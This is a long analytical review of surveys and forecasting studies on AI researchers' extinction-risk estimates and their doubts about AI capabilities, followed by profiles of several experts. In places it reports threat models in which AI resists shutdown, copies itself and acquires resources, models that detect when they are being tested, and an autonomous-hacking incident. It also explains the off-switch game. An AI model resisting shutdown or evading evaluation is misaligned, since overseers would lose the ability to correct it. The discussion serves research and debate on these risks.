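People who have never thought much about extinction may write "5%" to mean that it's unlikely but they aren't sure. In 2023 Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested how much the form of the question affects people's answers. College graduates who estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower.

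AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own figures. It argues that someone whose real guess was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, and that it's hard to see how they would get to 5%. But the graduates who answered in percentages did write 5%, and the argument doesn't explain why. A better defence is that AI researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions. If reflection led people to the tiny numbers, their median should have been lower.

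The low answers aren't necessarily more accurate. A list of freak accidents may lower an estimate, just as a percentage scale may raise it. The experiment changed the examples and the format together, so we can't tell which caused the difference. Still, the result suggests that many people have no stable p(doom) for a survey to measure. Among them, a correlation between p(doom) and views on AGI would partly reflect how they handle small numbers.

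Multiple-choice answers remove some of this noise but create other problems. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) gave people seven ranges, the lowest of which was "Under 5%". Someone whose estimate was 4% had to choose the same range as someone whose estimate was one in a billion. The five highest ranges were all above 20%, which may have led people to think such answers were normal.

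### "What one thing most worries you?"

Asking people what worries them gives a very different impression. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Of the 3,718 people who answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, about 3% named existential risk. More people named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and lost jobs (7%).

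The 3% figure depends partly on how the researchers sorted the answers. In Responsible AI UK's full list, 3.4% of answers fall under existential risk, 4.0% under alignment and control, 2.0% under advanced AI and 1.0% under disempowerment. Many people would count some of the last three as worries about existential risk. Together the four categories cover at most 10.4% of answers, and probably less, because one answer could fall into several categories.

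More importantly, a person's greatest worry may not be the worst outcome they think possible. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may be more worried about misinformation, which is already happening. This is consistent with the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which 86% of respondents said that false information deserves substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, a higher share than for any other scenario. So the two surveys don't contradict each other, and neither "researchers expect a 5% chance of doom" nor "researchers aren't worried about doom" is a fair summary of researchers' views.

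Capability sceptics' answers to an open question are particularly hard to interpret. One respondent's main worry was "The inability of people to recognize that current AI is not intelligent". This person doubts today's AI, but we can't infer their p(doom) from this answer. About 5% of respondents named the public's poor understanding of AI, and another 5% named hype. If we counted everyone who didn't mention extinction as a risk sceptic, we would classify capability sceptics as risk sceptics mainly because they had used their one answer to name a different worry.

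O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special access to the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. Answers that range from 0% to 70% do show the division, but a single number hides each person's own uncertainty, since someone who is quite sure of 5% and someone who has no idea may both answer 5%. One remedy is to ask for more than a probability, as Kauk did when he put the general extinction question to 241 LLMs and also asked each for a 90% interval and the most likely cause. The LLMs' answers are little evidence of what experts believe, since the models were trained on published polls, but researchers could ask people for the same three things.

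AI Impacts puts the response rate of O'Donovan's survey at 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6%. Both figures can be right, because 7.6% of the people invited started the survey and 4.3% were included in the analysis. Both are well below the 15% that AI Impacts achieved in its own survey.

### When the slowest option is already fast

Survey questions about AI's capabilities can measure beliefs poorly if they omit the answer sceptics would give. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute presented a panel of experts with three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. Even in the "slow" scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and make a song as good as a record label's. Critics said this was close to AGI and objected that there was no slower option. One of the report's authors replied that panellists were choosing the best match,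 so those who expected less could still choose "slow", and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened.

Both sides were partly right. Less than a year later, AI systems were solving open mathematical problems, which goes beyond the slow scenario, where they rarely find new solutions to hard problems. But a question that groups people who expect steady progress with people who expect none can't measure how sceptical either group is. It is also worrying that some informed people read the description as nearly AGI while others read it as what AI could already do. If they disagree that much about what AI can do today, their forecasts for 2030 combine their views of current AI with their expectations of progress.

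A second dispute was over what the numbers meant. The panellists predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but the institute at first reported the average answer for the "rapid" scenario, 23%, as if it were a probability. A panellist who was 60% sure of rapid progress so obvious that everybody would agree on it might predict 100%, the most likely share, or 60%, the average share. After critics pointed this out, the institute changed its report to match the question.

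### What else could make the two doubts go together

Even with perfect survey questions, doubt about AI's capabilities and doubt about its existential risk could be correlated without one causing the other. Five other explanations seem plausible, and researchers could test each of them.

People who fear AI are more likely to become safety researchers, and they may also expect AI to be more capable. In a large general survey, this can't account for much of the correlation between the two views. Only 10.3% of AI Impacts' respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them were safety researchers and differed from everyone else by one standard deviation on both questions, the resulting correlation would be only about 0.09. The effect matters more in small samples such as Field's. The simplest test is to calculate the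 correlation separately within each profession. A better one would question students before they choose a speciality and again some years later.

Field found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. If they also follow AI's progress less closely, unfamiliarity could explain their doubts about both its capabilities and its risk. Kestin and Soares measured how an hour of argument changed people's estimates of the risk at a Harvard event in March 2026. Soares, who runs a research institute that warns AI could cause human extinction, presented his case and then answered counterarguments and questions. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

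This is some evidence that hearing the arguments makes newcomers more worried, at least that same evening. But there was no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Before the event, those who knew the arguments well weren't noticeably more worried than those who didn't, which is not what the explanation predicts. A proper test would randomly assign researchers to spend an hour on the arguments about risk, on what AI can do, or on something unrelated, and ask about both beliefs a month later. Results from the group that learned only about AI's abilities would also show whether changing beliefs about those abilities changes p(doom).

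Researchers who study AI's present harms, often under the name of AI ethics, have long competed for attention with those who study its catastrophic risks. Someone in the first camp might reject both AGI and existential risk out of loyalty, because the other camp believes in both. A survey can miss this if it leaves out the venues where one camp publishes. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Surveys should include those conferences. They could then show every respondent the same statement about AI's abilities, attributed at random to a well-known ethics researcher, a well-known safety researcher or nobody. If loyalty affects the answers, the share of people who agree will depend on the name.

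Employees of AI companies might be inclined to doubt the risk but not the capability, because their employer benefits if people think its AI is powerful but not if they think it will kill them. This would weaken the correlation between the two doubts. A charity that works on AI safety has reason to emphasise both capability and risk. So far there is little sign that employers have a large effect on views of risk. Grace and colleagues found a median of about 5% in both industry and academia, and Responsible AI UK reports that both groups were equally likely to name existential risk as their main worry. But "industry" includes many firms that don't build advanced AI. Surveys would be more informative if they followed people who change jobs and asked whether they own shares in an AI company.

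**Distrust of big claims.** Some people discount anything that sounds like science fiction. They would doubt AGI and extinction for the same reason, without inferring one from the other. To test this, researchers could add questions about large claims unrelated to AI, such as the chance that fusion will supply a tenth of the world's electricity by 2060. They could then calculate how closely the two doubts are related among people who are equally sceptical in general:

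partial r = (r₁₂ − r₁₃ × r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²))

Suppose doubt about AGI and doubt about the risk correlate at 0.25, and each correlates at 0.5 with doubt about other large claims. The partial correlation between the first two, controlling for doubt about other large claims, is then zero.

### A questionnaire that would measure the link

A survey designed for this purpose could be short. Suppose it defines AGI as an AI system that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a typical professional, at no greater cost. It could then ask:

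1. **Present ability.** Imagine 100 problems that specialists in your field solved for the first time last month, each after about a week's work. How many would the best AI system available today have solved without help?
2. **Pattern matching.** How far do you agree that today's LLMs only recombine patterns from their training data, and do not reason?
3. **Current methods.** Suppose developers keep improving LLMs and nobody invents a fundamentally different method. What is the probability that they build AGI by 2100?
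4. **Eventual AGI.** What is the probability that somebody builds AGI, by any method, by the end of 2035? By the end of 2100?
5. **Goals.** Suppose AGI exists. What is the probability that some leading systems try to prevent people from shutting them down, although nobody designed them to?
6. **P(doom).** What is the probability that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, by the end of 2035? By the end of 2100?
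7. **Conditional p(doom).** Suppose somebody builds AGI by 2100. What is the probability that AI causes such an outcome by 2100? What is it if nobody builds AGI by then?

The separate questions on present ability and pattern matching would identify people who think LLMs can do almost anything but deny that they reason. The question about goals concerns behaviour, so respondents can answer it without deciding whether a machine can want something. A question about "current methods" needs careful wording. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI, but a person could hold that view and still expect better training methods for LLMs to produce it.

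The answers about 2100 can also be checked for consistency. If someone gives AGI a 60% chance, and puts the chance of doom at 10% if AGI arrives and 1% if it doesn't, their p(doom) should be 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1% = 6.4%. A respondent who had put their p(doom) at 1% could see the mismatch and decide which answer to change.

Half the respondents should answer the risk questions in percentages and half as "1 in X", and half of each group should see examples of rare events first. This would separate the effects of two changes that Karger and colleagues made together. Asking some people again a month later would show how reliable the answers are. With 1,000 respondents, a measured correlation of 0.25 would be compatible with true values from about 0.19 to 0.31, a much narrower range than with Field's 111 respondents.

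The most useful comparison would be between experts' ordinary p(doom) and their conditional p(doom), which assumes that somebody builds AGI. If capability sceptics are unworried about existential risk only because they think AGI is unlikely, their ordinary p(doom) should be lower than other experts', but their conditional p(doom) should be about the same. Those who doubt only current methods should also give estimates closer to everyone else's for 2100 than for 2035. If capability sceptics' conditional p(doom) is low too, doubt about AGI's arrival can't be the whole reason, and their answers about goals, other large claims and professional background might help explain the rest.

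## Do forecasters who disagree about the risk also disagree about capabilities?

Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people about AI's progress and its danger, then had them argue with one another for weeks or months. The first found that superforecasters and AI experts disagreed widely about the risk of extinction. The second found that people on opposite sides of a similar disagreement gave nearly the same odds that AI would surpass humans at almost all mental work by 2100.

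### The tournament

The first study was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* lists 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI or other dangers. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

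The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for other dangers, including nuclear weapons. The gap was widest for AI, and months of argument did little to close it.

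Different arrival dates for dangerous AI could explain an eightfold gap in extinction risk only if the dates were far apart. Suppose a superforecaster agreed with the experts about everything except whether AI capable of causing extinction would exist by 2100. If the experts put that at 90%, the superforecaster would have to put it at about 11% to reach the superforecasters' extinction risk estimate of 0.38%. Experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. If dangerous AI also arrived five years later, in 2050 instead of 2045, a risk spread evenly over the years to 2100 would fall by only 9%, whereas the superforecasters' estimate was 87% lower than the experts'.

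AI's performance in a mathematics competition is a poor guide to when it could threaten humanity, and the two groups may have disagreed more about later milestones. Both groups also expected AI to reach gold-medal standard later than 2025, when it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated AI progress. But the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, on subjects from AI to renewable energy. That record gives little reason to prefer either group's estimate for 2100.

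### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people to find out why they disagreed about AI risk (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and given good reasons for it. The other 11, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the team expected them to put the risk above 10%. The team began its search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

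The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The sceptics read the case for worrying about AI, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view of a larger question.

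The larger question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The definition leaves out a future in which billions of people live on under an AI that holds all the power. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% partly because they had come to think such a future more likely.

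Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median risk estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public were reacting to AI, not to anything the sceptics had said. The concerned group's final median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

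This result counts against Field's suggestion that experts doubt the risk because they don't know the arguments. These sceptics worked for weeks and could state the other side's best arguments much as the other side did, yet their median moved by 0.02 percentage points. Unfamiliarity may still explain the views of people who have never looked into the subject.

### Nearly the same odds of powerful AI

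The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that somebody would develop "powerful AI" by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Powerful AI meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and a panel of economists would decide whether it had arrived. (80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* lists this agreement beside the tournament's extinction figures, but it comes from the 22 people in the follow-up.)

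On these figures, doubt about whether powerful AI will be built explains almost none of the disagreement about risk. If all the risk comes from powerful AI, the sceptics' 0.12% implies about a 0.13% chance of catastrophe if it is built, and the concerned group's 20% implies about 23%. If the sceptics adopted the concerned group's odds of powerful AI, their estimate of the risk would fall slightly.

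The medians alone don't show that the same sceptics expected powerful AI and thought the risk was low. But no sceptic's final estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe was above 2%, and if all 11 answered, at least six must have put the chance of powerful AI this century at 90% or more. Even one such person would be enough to refute the claim that risk scepticism requires doubt about AI ever matching people. That six held both views after defending them for weeks is strong evidence that the combination can survive scrutiny, though it doesn't show how common the combination is.

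The agreement concerned any kind of AI, so a participant could share it and still doubt LLMs. One sceptic, whom the study calls Gus, thought new conceptual breakthroughs were needed to "move from pattern matching to what we think of as sentience". Gus did not regard superintelligence as inevitable by 2100, but put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%. Given that figure, Gus's reassurance must come mostly from doubting that such an AI will arrive in time or that it could succeed, so doubt about capability probably did matter in this case.

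Other sceptics doubted that surpassing people in 95% of domains would be enough to take over. They argued that:

- the remaining tasks might be important ones, as the last few difficulties with self-driving cars have been
- robots would lag behind software, and an AI would need physical abilities to control resources
- people might build powerful AI and then not use it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision.

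The median sceptic gave that last outcome a 20% chance by 2100, compared with 4% in the concerned group. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of them answered "never". The sceptics therefore do doubt AI's capabilities in one respect, which is whether it will soon be able to overpower humanity. Part of the 405-year difference is about people's choices, though, because even a very capable AI may have little power if nobody deploys it.

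### How the study scored cruxes

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the most promising, and about an hour each on four questions that the researchers had developed more carefully. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what their p(doom) would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated what each participant's p(doom) would have to be if the event did not happen.

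Rosenberg and colleagues scored each crux in two ways. "Value of information" measures how much one person expects to learn from the answer:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

Here C is the crux event, U is an existential catastrophe, and D measures the distance between two probabilities:

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The researchers compared each question's score with the maximum, which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Suppose someone has a p(doom) of 20% and gives an event a 35% chance. If the event would raise their p(doom) to 28% and its absence would lower it to 15.7%, a question about the event scores 2.1% of the maximum. The concerned group's best questions about the years to 2030 had similar scores.

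"Value of discrimination" measures how much learning the answer to a question should reduce the disagreement between two people. It is their present disagreement minus the disagreement they should expect to have once they know the answer. If their p(doom)s are a and b, their disagreement is D(a, b) + D(b, a).

The study illustrates this with two imaginary people, Alice and Bob. Alice is 99% sure that AGI will arrive and Bob is 99% sure that it won't, but both think it would bring a 60% chance of doom, so Alice's p(doom) is 60% and Bob's is 1%. Finding out whether AGI arrives should remove about 40% of their disagreement, and if it does arrive, they will agree completely. If capability scepticism explained risk scepticism, the study's sceptics should have resembled Bob, and its concerned participants should have resembled Alice.

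### The strongest cruxes

The question that most reduced disagreement removed only about 5% of it. The question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. Either the longer or the shorter version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

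The researchers illustrate the score with a typical pair, Blake and Yael, whose estimates were 0.2% and 22.9%. If evaluators found these abilities, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap. If evaluators didn't find them, Blake would stay at about 0.2% and Yael would fall to 19.4%. Blake and Yael's combined forecast puts the chance of finding them at 22%. On average, the gap should shrink by about one percentage point, mainly because Yael's estimate would fall if evaluators didn't find the abilities.

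The table gives each group's median answers to that question and to four others about what AI can do or how it might change the economy.

| Event (by 2030 unless stated) | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Concerned p(doom) if it happens / if not | Sceptics' p(doom) if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
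| AI solves one of a short list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 10% | 2% | 30% / 21% | 0.21% / 0.10% |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in a year (by 2070) | 43% | 2% | 26% / 20% | 0.50% / 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.00% / 0.10% |

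The sceptics were slightly more optimistic than the concerned group about AI's programming and twice as optimistic about its mathematics. They were much more doubtful about explosive economic growth, and the two groups' ranges on that question did not overlap. But the groups would still disagree about the risk if such growth happened, with a median estimate of 0.5% among the sceptics and 26% among the concerned group. Ten participants would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their minds. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

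The sceptics would respond more to evidence of dangerous behaviour. The finding about copying and shutdown would multiply their median estimate of the risk by ten, and two disasters caused by AI, the second larger than the first, would raise it to 1.3%. They gave these events chances of about 1% and 0.25% respectively, so they expected to learn little from either question.

For both groups, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more, and it scored 1.15% of the maximum for informativeness. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their p(doom), and it scored 2.4%. The median sceptic would ignore the safety researchers completely, so the answer to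 that question should increase the typical pair's disagreement by about 10%.

The researchers estimate that any single question about the years to 2030 could account for at most 5–10% of the gap. They did not ask what participants would think if several of the events happened together, so the combined effect could be larger. The answer to any question about the next few years also could not have moved the sceptics much on average, because someone whose p(doom) is 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will raise it to 1%.

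### More agreement over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about a broader set of harms over a longer period. The harms were human extinction, the loss of more than half the population, and a fall in people's median rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10.

| When AI first causes severe harm | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
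| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' first three figures add up to nearly 40%, not 30%, because each is a separate median. Even so, the groups clearly differ more about when severe harm will come than about whether it will. We would expect this from people who think dangerous AI will arrive slowly, but it would also fit people who think any safeguard will eventually fail.

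The broader definition matters as much as the longer period. The median sceptic gave these harms a 7.6% chance of happening before 2100, more than 60 times the 0.12% they gave existential catastrophe. Much of that 7.6% was for widespread misery without mass death. Sceptics gave a 4% chance that people would use AI to make life wretched, for instance by creating a worldwide surveillance state, which was twice the concerned group's figure. The median sceptic gave a 0.02% chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, compared with 12% in the concerned group. A permanent surveillance state could count as existential under a definition that includes disempowerment, so some of these sceptics may be less sceptical about existential risk than their group's 0.12% median makes them seem.

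### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to views not specific to AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals when humans arrived, and was more willing to rely on theory when a situation had no precedent. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. They disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humanity would survive alongside something smarter.

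One concerned participant said the groups start from different defaults, with sceptics listing what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and concerned people listing what would have to go right for it to survive. If five things must go wrong, each with a 25% chance once the previous ones have happened, the risk is about 0.1%. If five things must go right, each with a 95% chance, the risk is about 23%. These probabilities are invented, but the resulting risks are close to the two groups' original medians, and neither calculation depends on a pessimistic view of what AI can do.

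The groups also disagreed about AI's goals. Concerned participants thought a sufficiently advanced AI would very probably develop aims that made killing people useful or acceptable. Sceptics thought such aims were possible, but saw no good reason to think them more likely than harmless ones. Many also thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard, and that society would respond to early warnings. The study doesn't show how much each belief contributes to the disagreement about risk, because the questions it measured best were about events before 2030.

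### What 22 people can show

The researchers chose participants because they disagreed about the risk, so the study can't be used to estimate how views on capability and risk correlate among experts in general. It also can't separate the effect of being a superforecaster from that of being a sceptic, since nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and everyone in the concerned group was a domain expert. If the researchers had chosen sceptics who dismissed AGI altogether, the agreement on powerful AI would have disappeared.

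Taking part in the study may also have raised the sceptics' 90%, as they had been reading and hearing the case for powerful AI. Their very low estimates of the risk are less certain than their decimal places make them look, because the form of a question strongly affects small probabilities. The conditional forecasts are even less certain. When participants spent an hour instead of ten minutes on the question about two AI disasters, the concerned group's median p(doom) if those disasters happened fell from 37% to 17%. With only 11 people in each group, the ranking of many cruxes could easily be due to chance.

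Most of the cruxes have a deadline in 2030, so they can already resolve "yes" but not yet "no". The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 bears on two of them. One is whether AI can copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown, which the break-in does not show. The other is whether developers will try to disable an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power, and autonomous hacking counts as power-seeking. The break-in could resolve this second crux "yes" if OpenAI's response counts as disabling the system. Sceptics had given that crux a 5% chance and concerned participants 30%.

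Only a confirmed AI solution to the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems would settle the question about mathematics, so the Erdős problems that AI has solved don't count. Even after such a solution, the median sceptic expected to put p(doom) at 0.12%.

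## Which experts hold one scepticism without the other?

Gary Marcus, Stuart Russell and the safety researcher Steven Byrnes have all doubted that LLMs lead to AGI but still warned of disaster. Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor, Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and Jürgen Schmidhuber expect AI to become very powerful, or at least very important, but doubt that it will wipe people out. Emily Bender and Colin Fraser hold both doubts. The experts who hold only one must explain why it doesn't imply the other. They give different explanations, and different evidence would change their minds.

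### Marcus on weak AI with too much access

In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (March 2023), Marcus separated two dangers that people often treat as one. "AGI risk" comes from superintelligent machines that people can't control. "MAI risk" comes from "mediocre AI" that is unreliable but widely used and increasingly able to act on the world. He was worried about mediocre AI in the near term, though he still thought LLMs were an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI.

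Marcus argued that how much harm someone can do depends less on intelligence than on power, which often depends on access. He wrote that one idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. He noted that Adept had just raised $350 million to connect LLMs to almost any software, and that OpenAI had reported that a model tricked a person into solving a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out. He imagined terrorists using LLMs to spread propaganda, then starting a nuclear war or releasing a pathogen worse than covid, which could kill very many people, though perhaps not everyone. He said nobody knew how likely this was.

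Marcus made the same distinction in what he signed that year. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but not the May statement on extinction risk, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). He told Jammot (2023), in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, that extinction didn't personally concern him much "at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete.

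In May 2025 Gary Marcus debated the podcaster Liron Shapira over whether p(doom) is about 50% or less than 1%, according to the notes to *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*. Marcus later explained that he had thought extinction so unlikely partly because he didn't expect AI to be malicious any time soon. By July he had raised his estimate to 3%, at least triple what it had been in May, although his opinion of LLMs had not changed.

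Most of the scenarios Marcus fears, such as a terrible war caused by mediocre AI, would leave survivors and so fall short of an existential catastrophe. But his doubts about LLMs lead him to place the larger danger later, not to dismiss it. He called LLMs a "dress rehearsal" for later machines that might be much harder to control, and early in 2026 he argued in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that even ten or twenty years is not long to prepare for AGI.

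In the same post, he argues that people who warned that AGI was imminent made things worse by giving the LLM companies free publicity and helping to persuade the US government that LLMs were vital to the nation. Governments then began to use unreliable AI in war, which could make wars escalate by accident. If he is right, exaggerating AI's abilities itself creates danger.

### Coxon's resignation and Marcus's response

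Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, having previously worked at OpenAI for more than two years. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He gave up his Anthropic shares, so he had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate.

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that AI models are becoming harder to monitor as they improve, and that he quit because of this and the pressure to win. He said models now detect when someone is testing them. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, said the company does not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence, according to Fortune (2026). A commentary in Fortune (2026) criticised Coxon for saying little about what should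 happen next. He mainly asked researchers at AI companies to consider whether to start training a superintelligence without rigorously understanding its mind.

In *Two dire warnings* on 9 September, Marcus (2026) disputed Coxon's timing but not his account of the companies, and complained that Coxon said too little about the harm AI already does. The next day, Marcus defended Coxon against false claims about Coxon's career. Marcus distinguished between the beliefs of Coxon's colleagues, which Coxon was in a position to report, and matters outside Coxon's expertise.

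Marcus expects superintelligence eventually, but he doesn't think machines are trying to take over now or will be soon. A year earlier, he was similarly divided about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on extinction from AI, advising "Don't panic. Don't dismiss" in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* (2025).

Coxon could answer that Marcus has conceded most of what matters for policy. If superintelligence is coming and a decade or two is a short time to prepare, companies should understand their models before they train much stronger ones, whether or not 2030 is the right date. Marcus could accept that and still dispute the date, which matters because people who believe they have four years left may take desperate measures that would be foolish if they have twenty.

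### Russell on machines with the wrong objective

Whether Russell belongs in this group depends on the year. In February 2023 an amateur Go player, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a program of superhuman strength by slowly encircling its stones, a tactic that rarely appears in ordinary play. Russell took the result as a sign that such systems understand only situations like those in their training. On Sam Harris's podcast the following month, he and Marcus both seemed to think current methods would not be enough for AGI. Marcus found this obvious, but Russell was less certain and said some of GPT-4's answers had pushed him the other way. Russell has also estimated that AGI is one to four years away, so it would be wrong to describe him now as a firm capability sceptic.

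His argument about risk doesn't depend on which method succeeds. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he compares AI designers to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. He argues that if a machine's objective leaves out something people care about, the machine will do more damage the better it is at pursuing that objective. It will also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve its objective if it is off (an example of instrumental convergence).

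Russell's remedy is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2017) explains why this might help. Let U be how good the machine's planned action would be for people, with 0 for doing nothing. If the machine acts without asking, the expected value is E[U], the average over its uncertainty. If it proposes the action and lets a person who knows U decide, the expected value is E[max(U, 0)], because the person will block the action whenever U is negative. This is at least as high as the expected value of either acting without asking or doing nothing.

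Suppose the machine assigns a 60% chance to U being +10 and a 40% chance to U being −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and letting the person decide is worth 6. But if the person decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, the value of asking falls to 6 − 10e, so the machine should ignore anyone who is wrong more than 40% of the time. It also gains nothing by asking if it is certain of U. The remedy therefore works only while the machine is unsure of U and has reason to trust people's judgement.

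Russell's critics can cite LLMs as a good reply to his Midas story. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, said in a 2024 interview that AI systems have not turned out to be literal-minded genies. Someone can ask for a short program in a few words, and the model usually infers correctly what they left unstated. This weakens the Midas story as a description of everyday misunderstandings. But a system can know what people want and pursue something else, as a swindler does. Russell argued in 2023 that because people write in pursuit of their own goals, an LLM trained to imitate them might acquire such goals itself, and that nobody knew whether this had happened.

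### Byrnes on brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, expects AGI to come from algorithms like the brain's. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch during a person's life, including the cortex, and a part that contains innate drives, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. The innate part guides the learning part by making some outcomes rewarding and others unpleasant. The designers of a brain-like AGI would have to write a substitute for those drives.

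In *Foom & Doom*, a pair of essays from June 2025, Byrnes argued that LLMs would not reach superintelligence but that a brain-like design might do so suddenly, with little warning and surprisingly little computing power. He also thinks such an AI would by default pursue its aims ruthlessly. He thinks LLMs are fairly decent largely because their initial training makes them write what a person would write. A brain-like AI, he argues, would use its observations of people to predict rather than copy them, much as a hunter learns how deer behave without acting like one.

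Byrnes is so worried partly because he doubts that LLMs will lead to AGI. If he became convinced that they would, he would have to expect AGI sooner, but he might also think it less likely to be ruthless.

People are an obvious counterexample, since they have brains and most of them are not ruthless. Byrnes replies that human kindness depends on particular social drives that evolution built in, and that nobody yet understands them well enough to program them. In much of his research, he tries to identify these drives. This is a good answer about motives, but his forecast of a sudden arrival is harder to defend. The brain proves that some algorithm for general intelligence exists, but not that anyone is close to finding it, or that the first version would work well enough to take the world by surprise.

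### Safety experts also disagree about LLMs

Byrnes is not the only safety researcher to doubt LLMs. In a set of interviews from 2024, 17 AI safety experts discussed what the first human-level AI would look like. The interviewer defined human-level AI as a system that could do roughly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than a person. Seven expected something not radically different from the LLMs of the time, with better training and extra tools. Four leaned towards something quite different. The other six can't be counted on either side, because not every interview covered every question.

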